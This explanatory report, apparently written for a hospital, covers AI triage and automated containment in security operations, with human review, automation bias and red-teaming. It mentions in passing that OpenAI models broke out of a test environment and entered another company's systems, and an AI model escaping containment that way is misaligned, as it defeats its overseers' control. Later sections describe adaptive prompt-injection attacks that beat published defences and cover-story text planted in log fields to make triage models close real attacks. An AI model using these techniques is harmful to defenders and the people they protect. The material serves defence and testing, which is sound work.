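*SecRespond*, published in July 2026, gave 23 models a copy of the disk from each of ten compromised cloud computers, along with the security alerts. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to but often missed intrusions that had triggered no alerts. No model both found every problem and produced a complete repair plan for any of the computers. The test did not count wrongful containment, so it can't show whether newer models have become more cautious. The results suggest that a model shouldn't decide by itself that a computer is clean enough to reconnect.

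In November, Canale compared automatic containment with human review in the simulated company. Human review contained 32 cases, after a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 cases. About 2 of its 16 actions a day were mistaken, and a stricter policy reduced this to 1.3 of 14. These results are much better than those in Barnes's test, though the two tests measure different things. At the hospital, where real attacks are far rarer, most automatic actions could be mistakes.

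### Restricting what a model can request

Fixed rules can restrict which actions a model may request, much as they restrict which alerts it may close. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) gives each AI agent a manifest, a file that lists the actions it may request, the facts it must report and the number of log searches it may make. The agent can read a limited set of records but can't change anything. It then submits a report in a fixed format that states whether it has confirmed an attack and names the target. Ordinary software rejects the report if a required field is missing or the requested action isn't on the manifest.

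The researchers tested two such agents in 18 simulated ransomware attacks on a small company. The only action on either manifest was to block a network connection. In 13 trials the agent blocked the right connection, between 26 and 76 seconds after receiving its first instructions, and the attacker stole nothing. In four trials the software rejected the agent's answer because the final report was missing, and in one the agent decided it had not confirmed an attack. In each of those five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

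A manifest therefore limits wrong actions but may also block correct ones. In one rejected trial, the agent wrote eight reports during its investigation but did not include one in its last message. Barbieri and colleagues defend the strict rule because an agent may revise its conclusion, and an earlier report might rest on evidence it later discarded. The hospital could keep the rule and still send every rejected report to an analyst immediately.

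GPT-5.2 blocked the right connection in all six trials, despite its poor results in Barnes's test. The narrower choice of actions may have helped, but the task was also easier. Every trial involved a real attack of the same kind, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would block something on an ordinary day. The system has no time limits on blocks and can't require approval from several people.

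One trial shows why a manifest should define targets narrowly. The malware and the company's monitoring system both sent data to the same internet address, through different ports (numbered channels on one machine). The agent blocked only the malware's port. Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring too.

In Koutidis and colleagues' system, the model picks an action from a short list, such as blocking an address or quarantining a file, and supplies the target. Other software checks the target's format and builds the command from a template, so the model never writes a command itself. In staged attacks, these checks stopped the model's mistakes before any command ran. But a format check accepts any valid internet address, so it wouldn't stop the model from blocking the medication program's update server. The list also includes deleting a file, which the hospital should leave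 out because quarantining the file stops it just as well and staff can undo the quarantine.

The format check lacks a list of protected assets, which software may never isolate, block or lock without a person's approval. The hospital could start from the list of suppliers' servers that its threat intelligence platform already checks, and add the records server, theatre workstations and the accounts that doctors use in emergencies. The list must also cover the less obvious systems these depend on, such as the server that checks logins. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes trying each containment action on a simulated copy of the network first to see whether it would bring down anything else, and preparing a script to undo it. The simulation would help find forgotten dependencies if the copy were accurate, which is difficult to ensure in a hospital that adds equipment every week.

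Attackers who learn which systems are on the list may prefer to hide on them, so the protected systems need closer monitoring than the rest and an analyst who can respond at any hour.

### A security update that crashed eight million computers

An automatic security change can do harm without any attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its endpoint agents. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), this was a routine update to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices.

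CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to the rules' type, which defined 21 inputs when the agent's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the agent never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the agent tried to read the missing input, read past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

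CrowdStrike's software for catching faulty rules also assumed 21 inputs, so it approved the update. The company's tests and several earlier releases had succeeded because their rules ignored the last input. A hospital could easily make the same kind of mistake if a playbook has run safely for months on office laptops and then runs on a ward computer under conditions nobody tested.

Withdrawing the update did not restore the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows agents were online again. The hospital should judge whether an action is reversible by how long normal work would take to resume, not by how quickly software could cancel the command.

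CrowdStrike's fixes included releasing new rules in stages. The rules now go to a small test group, then to increasingly larger groups, with a pause after each to check for crashes, false alarms or slow computers. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates. The hospital could update the IT department's computers first, then the offices, and the wards last.

It can release its own playbooks in the same way. For the first few weeks, a new playbook would only record what it would have done. It could then act on a few office laptops and, if analysts found hardly any mistakes, on more of them. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and entered another company's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly recommended increasing AI agents' autonomy only as confidence grows, and keeping a way to halt them.

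Staged release delays protection, so in an emergency the hospital might try a new block on 50 office computers for only ten minutes before extending it to the other 4,950. That would expose a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers soon after they received the rules. It wouldn't reveal the harm from blocking the medication program's update server, because the ward software would run normally until it missed an important fix.

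### Equipment that controls physical processes

Some of the hospital's computers control the ventilation in operating theatres, the supply of oxygen and the refrigerators that store blood. Engineers call these systems operational technology, and a wrong command to one can injure someone before any analyst sees it.

In December 2025, CISA (the US government's cyber security agency) and the Australian Signals Directorate jointly published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The guidance advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies want operators to be able to bypass the AI, and to define in advance when a system should fall back on conventional controls. They also urge caution with AI that directly influences equipment, because a problem can grow before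 the operators notice it. Koutidis and colleagues report that NIST's guide to industrial systems restricts automatic containment to actions that operators have vetted. They consider their own design suitable for such systems but have not tested it on one.

Isolating a suspicious computer, the usual remedy, can be dangerous here because the ventilation controller may depend on readings from another machine. The hospital's security software should alert the engineers and leave the equipment alone. It could still usefully cut the connection between the office network and the building controls, provided that the engineers have tested the ventilation, oxygen and refrigeration without it. An intruder in the finance office then couldn't reach the equipment, which would keep running.

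### Attacks that don't wait for an analyst

The case for full automation is that an attacker may finish before a person reads the alert. Unit 42 reviewed more than 750 incidents from 2025 and found that the time attackers needed to steal data had fallen to 72 minutes, from 285 the year before, according to BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*. In October 2026, Microsoft reported that AI had shortened several stages of an attack from days to minutes, according to The Straits Times.

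Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which one person directed several AI agents. In less than ten hours, the agents mapped a company's network, collected passwords from its program code and took over administrator accounts. Unit 42 estimates that human attackers would have needed about two weeks. The agents also set up several separate ways back into the network, so isolating a single computer would not have removed them. Unit 42 recommends automatic playbooks that cancel passwords, end login sessions and isolate cloud accounts at the same time.

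People don't always judge well under these conditions either. Philippa Cogswell of Unit 42 told The Straits Times that responders face "record levels of burnout and decision paralysis" as they make critical decisions with incomplete data. A tired analyst working at night may do no better than a playbook that colleagues wrote and tested under less pressure.

These are strong arguments for responding at night, but they don't justify giving software authority over everything. Unit 42 and Microsoft both sell security products. An on-call analyst would also have time to intervene in a ten-hour attack, though one that began at 10 p.m. would be over before the day shift arrived. In Canale's simulation, human review took a median of about 29 minutes, which would be fast enough for a 72-minute attack but not a ten-minute one. The Straits Times describes a test by the security company Ensign InfoSecurity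 in which all ten AI models broke into a system, but at least half had trouble stealing logins and moving between machines consistently.

In Unit 42's case, the agents tried to plant hidden access in the files that configure the company's cloud systems. Fixed restrictions on changing those files stopped them, without any need to detect the attack. Unit 42 recommends requiring several people to review such changes. Human approval here slows the attacker down but hinders the defenders little, because they rarely need to change those files in a hurry.

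A common compromise is to let short, reversible containment run first and have a person review it afterwards. This works well for a ward laptop with a spare nearby, because the nurse can change machines, the intruder loses access within seconds, and an analyst has an hour to look at the evidence. It works badly for the records server, because the four hours of checks and restarts would follow even if the software reconnected it after one minute. Automatic expiry reduces the harm from a mistake only when most of that harm comes from the length of the interruption.

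Narrow containment may also fail to stop an intruder who has several ways in, while containment wide enough to stop everything would do the most damage if it were a mistake. The hospital can sometimes avoid this choice by acting on one person's account across many systems. If the clerk's account looks stolen, a playbook can end all its sessions and cancel its passwords everywhere at once, and a mistake would still affect only the clerk. The playbook would miss any access the intruder had set up under another name.

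Reviewing actions afterwards also requires a reviewer who has time and will catch the mistakes. At 20 minutes each, the 16 automatic actions a day in Canale's company would take more than five hours to review, and the hospital is much larger. If reviews fall behind, containment meant to be temporary may last all day, or expire before anyone has looked at it.

The hospital has to decide in advance what happens when the time runs out. If the computer reconnects automatically, an intruder could wait out the isolation, and *SecRespond*'s results give little reason to trust a model's claim that the machine is clean. If the computer stays isolated and the isolation was a mistake, the disruption will last much longer than an hour. A ward laptop could reconnect only to the medication program until an analyst has examined it. Nobody needs the finance computer before eight, so it can stay offline until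 then.

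## Organising human review that catches the machine's mistakes

The analyst who examines the isolated ward laptop will probably start with the triage model's summary. If the summary is wrong, the hospital depends on the analyst to notice. People are unreliable at this, so the hospital should treat its analysts as another layer of defence and measure how often they miss something, as it does with a sensor.

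### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose the triage model is wrong in 10% of cases and an analyst reviews all of them. If the analyst never overturns a correct answer, then

cases still wrong = model's error rate × share of its errors that the analyst misses

If the model gets 10% of cases wrong, an analyst who catches 80% of its errors reduces that to 2%, while one who catches only 10% of them reduces it to 9%. In the second case, the hospital pays for the review and gets almost nothing from it.

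An analyst who judges 80% of alerts correctly working alone may catch far fewer than 80% of the model's errors. The evidence that misled the model, such as a note claiming an administrator approved the traffic, may mislead the analyst too. The analyst has also usually seen the model's answer first.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when the evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. Isolating a clean laptop because the model called it infected is an error of commission, while overlooking an intrusion because the model did not flag it is an error of omission.

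### Analysts without AI

Analysts also make mistakes without AI. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 full-time analysts had 30 minutes to judge six past cases from their own SOC. They were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%) and gave a wrong answer or none in the other 12. On the two cases that were real threats, they were right 19 times out of 24.

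In a study of six cases at one SOC, analysts both gave the right answer and explained it correctly in only 22 of 72 decisions. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who could explain a decision. This is a bad sign for review, because an analyst who relies on intuition has little basis for rejecting a model's fluent argument for the opposite answer. The cases were ordinary, so the study provides a baseline but no evidence about alerts designed to deceive.

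Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alarms that turn out not to matter. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres (SOCs). The 99% in the title was one lead analyst's estimate, and most of those alarms were "benign triggers", where the rule worked as written but the activity was legitimate. At one company, every sale of a folding side table called a "drop table" set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command for deleting data.

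Alahmadi and colleagues also recount the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. The interviews suggest why flooding might work, but they record what practitioners thought. The researchers did not measure how many attacks tired analysts miss.

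AI reduces the number of alerts but adds the work of checking its output. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* describes an ISC2 survey in which 63% of security professionals said they now spent more time on such checks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. Nearly all of them rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks from language models. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one security chief said. A few admitted that they themselves did not always check a model's output.

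### What analysts do when the AI is wrong

Analysts who can choose how to use a language model rarely ask it for a verdict. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one security company put to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% were about commands, usually what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked whether something was malicious. But the model was in a separate window and could not see the company's systems. The hospital's triage model, by contrast, attaches a verdict to every alert, whether or not the analyst wants one. The study also did not record whether the answers were right, so it can't show how often the model's explanations misled analysts.

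Microsoft has run several randomised trials of its security assistant. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues found that it made both novices and professionals faster and more accurate at tasks such as summarising incidents and analysing scripts. According to Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO*, accuracy rose by 7% and speed by 22%. These averages are a good reason to use an assistant, but they don't show what happens when it is wrong.

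A later Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), did test that. In it, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's verdict on every email and could read its explanation. The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue, a false "malicious" verdict and a false "not malicious" verdict, each with a plausible explanation.

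The table shows how often analysts judged an email wrongly. The group without AI never saw the verdicts.

| AI's verdict on the email | Wrong with AI | Wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", false | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", false | 46% | 17% |

When the AI was right, it helped analysts a great deal with harmless emails. When it wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack as those who didn't. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the difference could easily be due to chance. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers who miss 17% of its errors leave 1.7% of all cases wrong, while reviewers who miss 46% leave 4.6% wrong.

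The order of the emails may explain part of the gap. The group with AI saw the supposedly malicious emails first, so they had reason to expect harmless mail by the time they reached the one falsely labelled "not malicious". A real SOC would probably sort its queue the same way.

This experiment comes closer to deliberate deception than the others, but it involved no attacker. Bono took the false explanations from similar, harmless emails. An attacker who shaped the email to produce a particular explanation might have fooled more people. One in five emails was malicious, a far higher share than among the hospital's alerts, so analysts there would have less reason to stay watchful.

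Microsoft's product normally closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono supports this because analysts tend to agree with those verdicts and skipping them saves a lot of time. On the original emails, analysts working this way found 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute as analysts without AI. But analysts also caught 54% of the false "not malicious" verdicts in the table when they reviewed them. If the AI flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team finds 70%. If analysts also reviewed the rest, they would find about 81%. An attacker trying to get malicious emails classified as "not malicious" benefits most when nobody reviews those verdicts.

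Smaller studies help explain when people defer to the AI. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 58 people who were not security analysts to judge emails or network traffic with help from older language models. After seeing the AI's advice, participants corrected a mistake in 28 cases and abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in eight. In the email task, confident wording raised the odds that people would follow the advice almost fivefold. The models made their errors without an attacker's influence, but an attacker whose text makes a model sound certain could exploit the same weakness.

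Rates look lower in other studies. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That total includes assessments where the AI was right, so the figure isn't comparable with Bono's 46%. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and American military cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The hospital has to measure both kinds of mistake, because an analyst who rejects every verdict would be no use either.

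### Evidence first, verdict second

Before seeing the model's verdict, the analyst should examine the original log lines, the email or the file's recorded behaviour and record a first judgement. *Trusting the Tool* reports that, in experiments in other fields, deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Singh and colleagues also recommend showing evidence instead of recommendations in investigations, though they warn that delaying the AI's answer can make people ignore good advice. Nobody has yet tested this order of review on SOC analysts facing an attacker.

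Bono's group without AI missed fewer attacks but wrongly flagged 35% of ordinary harmless emails. The hospital could see a similar trade-off, and that many false alarms would be unmanageable in a queue where nearly everything is harmless. The second step, showing the model's verdict after the analyst has recorded a judgement, therefore matters as much as the first. If the two disagree, the case needs a closer look.

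A summary is a poor substitute for the original record. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, which found that fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it only when checking the answer is easier than doing the task unaided. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees had noticed that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

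The screen should also show where each piece of evidence came from and whether an outsider could have written it. An analyst who sees "approved by the administrator" beside a label saying that a website visitor supplied the text has good reason to doubt it. Ordinary software should add these labels rather than the model, because practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that a model's own citations are sometimes unreliable. No trial has shown how much such labels help analysts.

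Analysts also need to look things up outside the alert. The professionals who accepted generated threat reports had no chance to do so. But access alone isn't enough. Moosmann and colleagues' participants often complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's equipment list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. The hospital should put the computer's owner, its normal use and the list of authorised security tests one click away. How many deceptions this would catch is unknown.

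### Second reviewers, test cases and a limit on work

For rare actions with serious consequences, such as cutting off the records server, a second person should review the evidence. If each reviewer independently missed 46% of the model's errors, both would miss 21%. But if the second reviewer first sees that a colleague agreed with the model, both could miss close to 46%, so the two should decide separately. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees favoured requiring two people's approval, but no trial has measured how many errors this catches in a SOC.

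The hospital can test its reviewers with cases whose correct verdict is known. Its own testers can stage an attack, attach a false "benign" verdict to the resulting alert and put the alert in the normal queue. Bono's trial shows that planted verdicts can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in average accuracy. There is no direct evidence on whether regular testing makes analysts more careful.

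A few test cases give only a rough estimate of how often analysts catch the model's mistakes. If they catch 16 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. At five cases a day, the hospital would have 100 in under three weeks. Some should contain text written to mislead both the model and the analyst, because a model's ordinary mistakes are probably easier to catch. Others should carry a correct verdict, so that analysts can't pass by rejecting everything. The response software must recognise the test cases and take no action on them, because otherwise a test could disconnect a ward.

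A daily limit on cases gives analysts time for all these checks. At five minutes each, 75 cases take just over six hours. The 75-case limit comes only from this arithmetic, as no study has established how many alerts an analyst can review well in a day. The closest evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists give in to wrong advice more often, but their mistakes were larger when they did. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards speed over careful review.

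An attacker could use up the review limit with decoy alerts. Cases beyond the limit should go to an on-call analyst or wait in a queue ranked by the harm they could do. If the software closed them automatically, an attacker could avoid human review by sending enough decoys.

### What sampling can and cannot cover

People can't review everything. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years, or almost 79,000 a day. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that two thirds of SOC teams can't keep up, and that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

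The hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its triage model closes 900 of the 1,010 daily alerts and sends 110 to analysts. Reviewing the 900 as well would take another 75 hours a day, but reviewing a random sample of 30 would take two and a half. The 110 alerts, the sample and five test cases make 145 cases a day, or about 12 hours of work, which two analysts could manage within a limit of 75 cases each.

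The table shows what a daily sample of 30 would find, assuming that the reviewer recognises every wrongly closed alert in it.

| What the model wrongly closes | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 45 alerts a day (5%) | 79% on the first day, 95% within two days |
| One alert a day | 3% on a given day, 64% within 30 days |
| Five alerts from a single intrusion | About 16% |

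Sampling works for mistakes that the model makes often. It would quickly reveal a faulty update or a misleading message that an attacker sent on a large scale. It also works for floods of nearly identical alerts, since an analyst can group them and check a few, provided that software first picks out any with a different target or effect.

Sampling will probably miss a single intrusion. Even if the sample included one of the intrusion's alerts, the analyst might not open it until the next day, and an attacker who needs 72 minutes to steal data would have finished by then. The hospital can use sampling to measure how well the model works and sometimes to find an old intrusion, but sampling can't replace review before a decision that would let an attacker do serious harm.

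Even if analysts check 900 closed alerts in a month and find no mistakes, the true error rate could be about 0.33%, which is three wrongly closed alerts a day. If analysts recognise only half of the mistakes they see, there could be six a day. The sampled alerts should therefore appear in the ordinary queue without the model's verdict, so that analysts don't know the model has already closed them.

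The 110 alerts that go to analysts should include every alert about the records server, theatre equipment or emergency accounts, every use of a decoy password, and every case where the only evidence for a "benign" verdict is text an outsider could have written. For the rest, the hospital can sample new kinds of alert more heavily than familiar ones. It should keep some of the sample purely random, because an attacker who learned which alerts receive extra attention would try to make an attack look like the others.

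If the analysts can't handle even these must-review cases, the hospital needs more analysts, better detection rules or fewer systems that a wrong verdict could endanger, because a larger random sample wouldn't help.

### Signs that review has stopped working

Human review tends to weaken gradually. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that people come to trust a model in daily life, skip a check at work because nothing has gone wrong, and then skip it "again and again". In a hospital where this happened, a person would still officially approve every decision.

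A very high approval rate is one warning sign that reviewers may be missing the model's errors. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors and rejects no correct answers will approve 92% of its answers, while one who catches only 10% will approve 99%. But if the model is wrong in only 1% of cases, a good reviewer should also approve about 99%. The hospital can therefore interpret the approval rate only if it has measured the model's error rate separately, on cases that people judged without seeing the model's verdict.

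Very short review times are another warning sign. One of the weakest participants in Moosmann and colleagues' study finished all six cases in 18 of the 30 minutes, expressed high confidence and never looked at the detailed fields. One explanation from the weakest group was that the system had prevented the action, so it was fine. The hospital can record how long each review takes and whether the analyst opened the original evidence. Some alerts take only seconds to review, so it should compare times for the same kind of alert.

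Normal review times are weak evidence that analysts are catching the AI's mistakes, though. In Bono's study, analysts with AI took about 51 minutes to review 25 emails and those without took 57, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the analysts with AI missed far more of the attacks that the AI had classified as harmless than those without it did. (The paper gives the times in seconds, presumably by mistake, since that would allow only about two seconds per email.)

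Missed test cases are the most direct sign that analysts are overlooking the model's mistakes, because the hospital knows the right answer. If analysts catch 40% of mistakes instead of 80%, a model that is wrong in 10% of cases would leave 6% of cases wrong instead of 2%. Until the hospital finds the cause, it should let the model close fewer alerts and give each analyst fewer cases a day, even if some low-risk alerts have to wait.

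## Testing the whole defence with attackers who adapt

Planted test cases measure how often analysts catch the triage model's mistakes, but not whether an intruder could get past the sensors, the model and the analysts in a single attack. To find that out, the hospital needs a red team, testers who attack their own organisation's defences with permission. The testers should change their attack whenever it fails, because a real intruder would.

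### A red-team exercise at the hospital

The testers first name a harmful outcome that everyone will recognise if it happens, such as "copy 1,000 patient records without any analyst opening a case within an hour". "Fool the triage model" is a poor choice, because the model can close an alert about an attack that still reaches an analyst through another alert. Another exercise could aim for the opposite mistake, such as getting the software to isolate five clean ward laptops.

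Next, they write down what the attacker knows, sees and can change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers with full access to a model (white-box), attackers who see its scores and attackers who see only its answers. An intruder at the hospital would normally see none of this, although a cancelled password would reveal that an alert had got through. The intruder might also buy the same product and practise on it. The hospital should therefore test its defence against both an attacker who sees nothing and one who knows the design and receives every verdict.

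The number of tries an attacker gets also matters. A stranger can send thousands of requests to the appointment website, but someone using the clerk's stolen password may get only one or two tries before the hospital locks the account.

The exercise should run on a separate copy of the defence, whose containment orders reach only test computers. The copy must not send anything to shared services. If a tester's false report reached the hospital's MISP community, partners might block a real supplier, and test files uploaded to VirusTotal could end up in other companies' training data. The hospital must also keep the test material out of its own training data and reference store. An AI attacker needs especially strict network limits, because OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The copy should use the real triage model, because a simulated analyst has already been shown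 to behave differently from a real one.

The testers then attack each layer separately. They give an altered file directly to the file sensor, a false report to the threat intelligence platform and an alert containing hostile text to the triage model. This reveals weaknesses that another layer would otherwise hide. Afterwards they attempt the whole attack, from the first email to the copied records. The file now has to pass the sensor and still work, and the text that misleads the model must not make an analyst suspicious. The testers can also flood the queue during this attempt.

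After each successful attack, the hospital fixes the weakness and the testers try again, knowing how the fix works. They need new attacks, because repeating the old one only shows whether the fix stops that attack. The hospital keeps the old attacks as regression tests and reruns them after every change to check that earlier fixes still work.

Canale built an automatic regression test for the simulated company. It generates a new period of activity and fails if any measure is more than three standard deviations worse than its average over ten earlier runs. The test would catch a broken component but could miss a gradual decline. One design found 76% of attacks on average, with a spread of 4 percentage points. If that spread is one standard deviation, detection could fall to 64% before the test failed.

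### Listing the attacks to try

Testers tend to try the attacks they already know. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI that includes the VirusTotal incident, can help them find others. It groups attack techniques by the attacker's aim, which it calls a tactic. The May 2026 release has about 101 techniques and 16 tactics, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders. The two tactics with no equivalent in conventional security are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack in advance, for example by training a copy of the model to practise on.

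For each technique, the hospital can identify which of its tools an attacker could reach and write at least one test. For example, the copy of ATLAS in MISP includes spamming an AI system with "chaff data", a form of flooding. The hospital could try this against the file sensor, the triage model and the analysts' daily limit, since each might fail at a different volume.

The list needs regular updates. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project and a move to monthly releases. The project also produced code for staging attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. If the hospital can't test everything, it can use the catalogue's maturity levels to set priorities. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked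 in research, so the hospital could start with techniques that have stronger evidence than that.

Testing every technique on the list would still not show that the defence is robust. The best evidence for this comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional intrusion methods. Security teams often colour a technique green on a chart if they have a detection rule for it. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, points out that the rules might detect only two of eight known variants of a technique, and recommends reporting this as 2/8. Even those two detections may be fragile, since a rule that matches a particular file name stops working when the attacker renames the file.

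In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules of three commercial products in October 2022. Each product covered between 48% and 55% of the framework's 191 techniques. Coverage fell to about 25% when the researchers left out rules that the vendors rated as low or medium risk. They also compared the vendors' rules for 37 specific threats, such as a particular piece of malware, and found that vendors often labelled the same threat with different techniques. Two products with the same coverage may therefore detect quite different attacks.

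In Canale's simulation, hand-written signatures covered 16 of the 20 techniques the attacks used, but detected none of the attacks within the limit of ten false alerts a day.

A list of attack techniques is most useful for finding what a test has left out. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a test that leaves out a technique can overstate robustness, however cleverly the attacker adapts within the others. The hospital therefore needs both a broad list and an attacker who adapts. It should also add its own weak points to the list, such as a login shared by a whole ward, because no public catalogue will contain them.

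### Why fixed attack texts mislead

Researchers often test a defence against prompt injection with a published set of attack texts. The texts worked on an earlier model, and the developers of a new defence have usually seen them. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and two to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

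Each attack repeated the same four steps. The attacker proposed texts, scored the system's responses, selected the most promising attempts and used them to write the next ones. In some tests, a language model rewrote earlier attempts. In others, the researchers trained an attack model with reinforcement learning. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

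| Type of defence | Defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Changes to the model's instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training against known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
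| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard set of office tasks. PIGuard had let through 0.9% in Wen and colleagues' tests, which drew on the same collection of tasks but used a different underlying model. A hospital that chose its filter based on those results would have expected almost complete protection.

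Keeping MELON's design secret helped only a little. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

These percentages measure how often an attacker eventually found a text that worked, after many tries and with detailed feedback, so they do not mean that nearly every hostile message gets through. The reinforcement learning attack, for example, used 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. Someone writing into the hospital's logs would rarely get so much feedback. The defences also protected models that are now more than a year old, and none of the tests involved security alerts. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worthwhile because they stop less skilled attackers.

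On a selection of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with the combined results of many people, so it doesn't show that a typical tester would beat the program.

Automated attackers also learned to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, one earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, though this did not measure how well the defence worked. The researchers therefore checked every successful attack by hand. The hospital can avoid much of this problem by scoring real outcomes, such as whether the test records left the network, instead of asking another language model whether the attack looked successful.

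### An attacker who sees the verdicts

Canale tested triage models against both fixed and adaptive attacks. In the fixed test, the simulator added standard instructions to fields that an intruder could write, and Canale compared each case with and without them. The added text led Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, the smaller model, to close one attack but keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. It did not lead Gemini 4 to close any. About one verdict in ten changed regardless of the text, so these differences mean little. A hospital that ran only the fixed test would conclude that hostile text hardly affects its triage model.

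In the adaptive test, another language model played the attacker. It wrote text for fields that the intruder legitimately controlled, saw only the verdict and tried again. Flash-lite closed the alerts for 19 of the 46 attacks with such a field without any added text, so the attacker worked on the other 27. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28, leaving 24. The policy in the table is the limit on closing alerts that Canale also used in the other triage tests.

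| Triage model | Closed after 1 try | Closed after 4 tries | Closed after 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Flash-lite with the policy | Not reported | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 17% | 17% | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 with the policy | Not reported | 8% | Not tested |

Without the policy, flash-lite closed 34 of the 46 attacks (74%), including the 19 that needed no deception. The policy helped considerably, but the attacker still got 8 of the 27 past it.

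The results also show why a test needs the full number of tries. If each try against flash-lite had an independent 22% chance of success, eight tries would have worked on about 87% of the attacks, but they worked on only 56%. With Gemini 4, four independent tries would have worked on about half of them, but the last three tries added nothing. Some attacks are evidently easy to disguise and others very hard, so the hospital can't predict the result of eight tries from one.

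The winning texts were plausible cover stories. Canale's instructions to treat every field as untrusted data gave the models little protection, because a cover story misleads through false information and contains no commands for them to refuse. Checking the story against the hospital's own records can still show that it is false.

The model classified the case as malicious in 85% of the attempts against flash-lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4. An intruder who experimented on the hospital's live system would therefore raise many alerts, and the hospital could search its log store for a series of similar cases with slightly different explanations.

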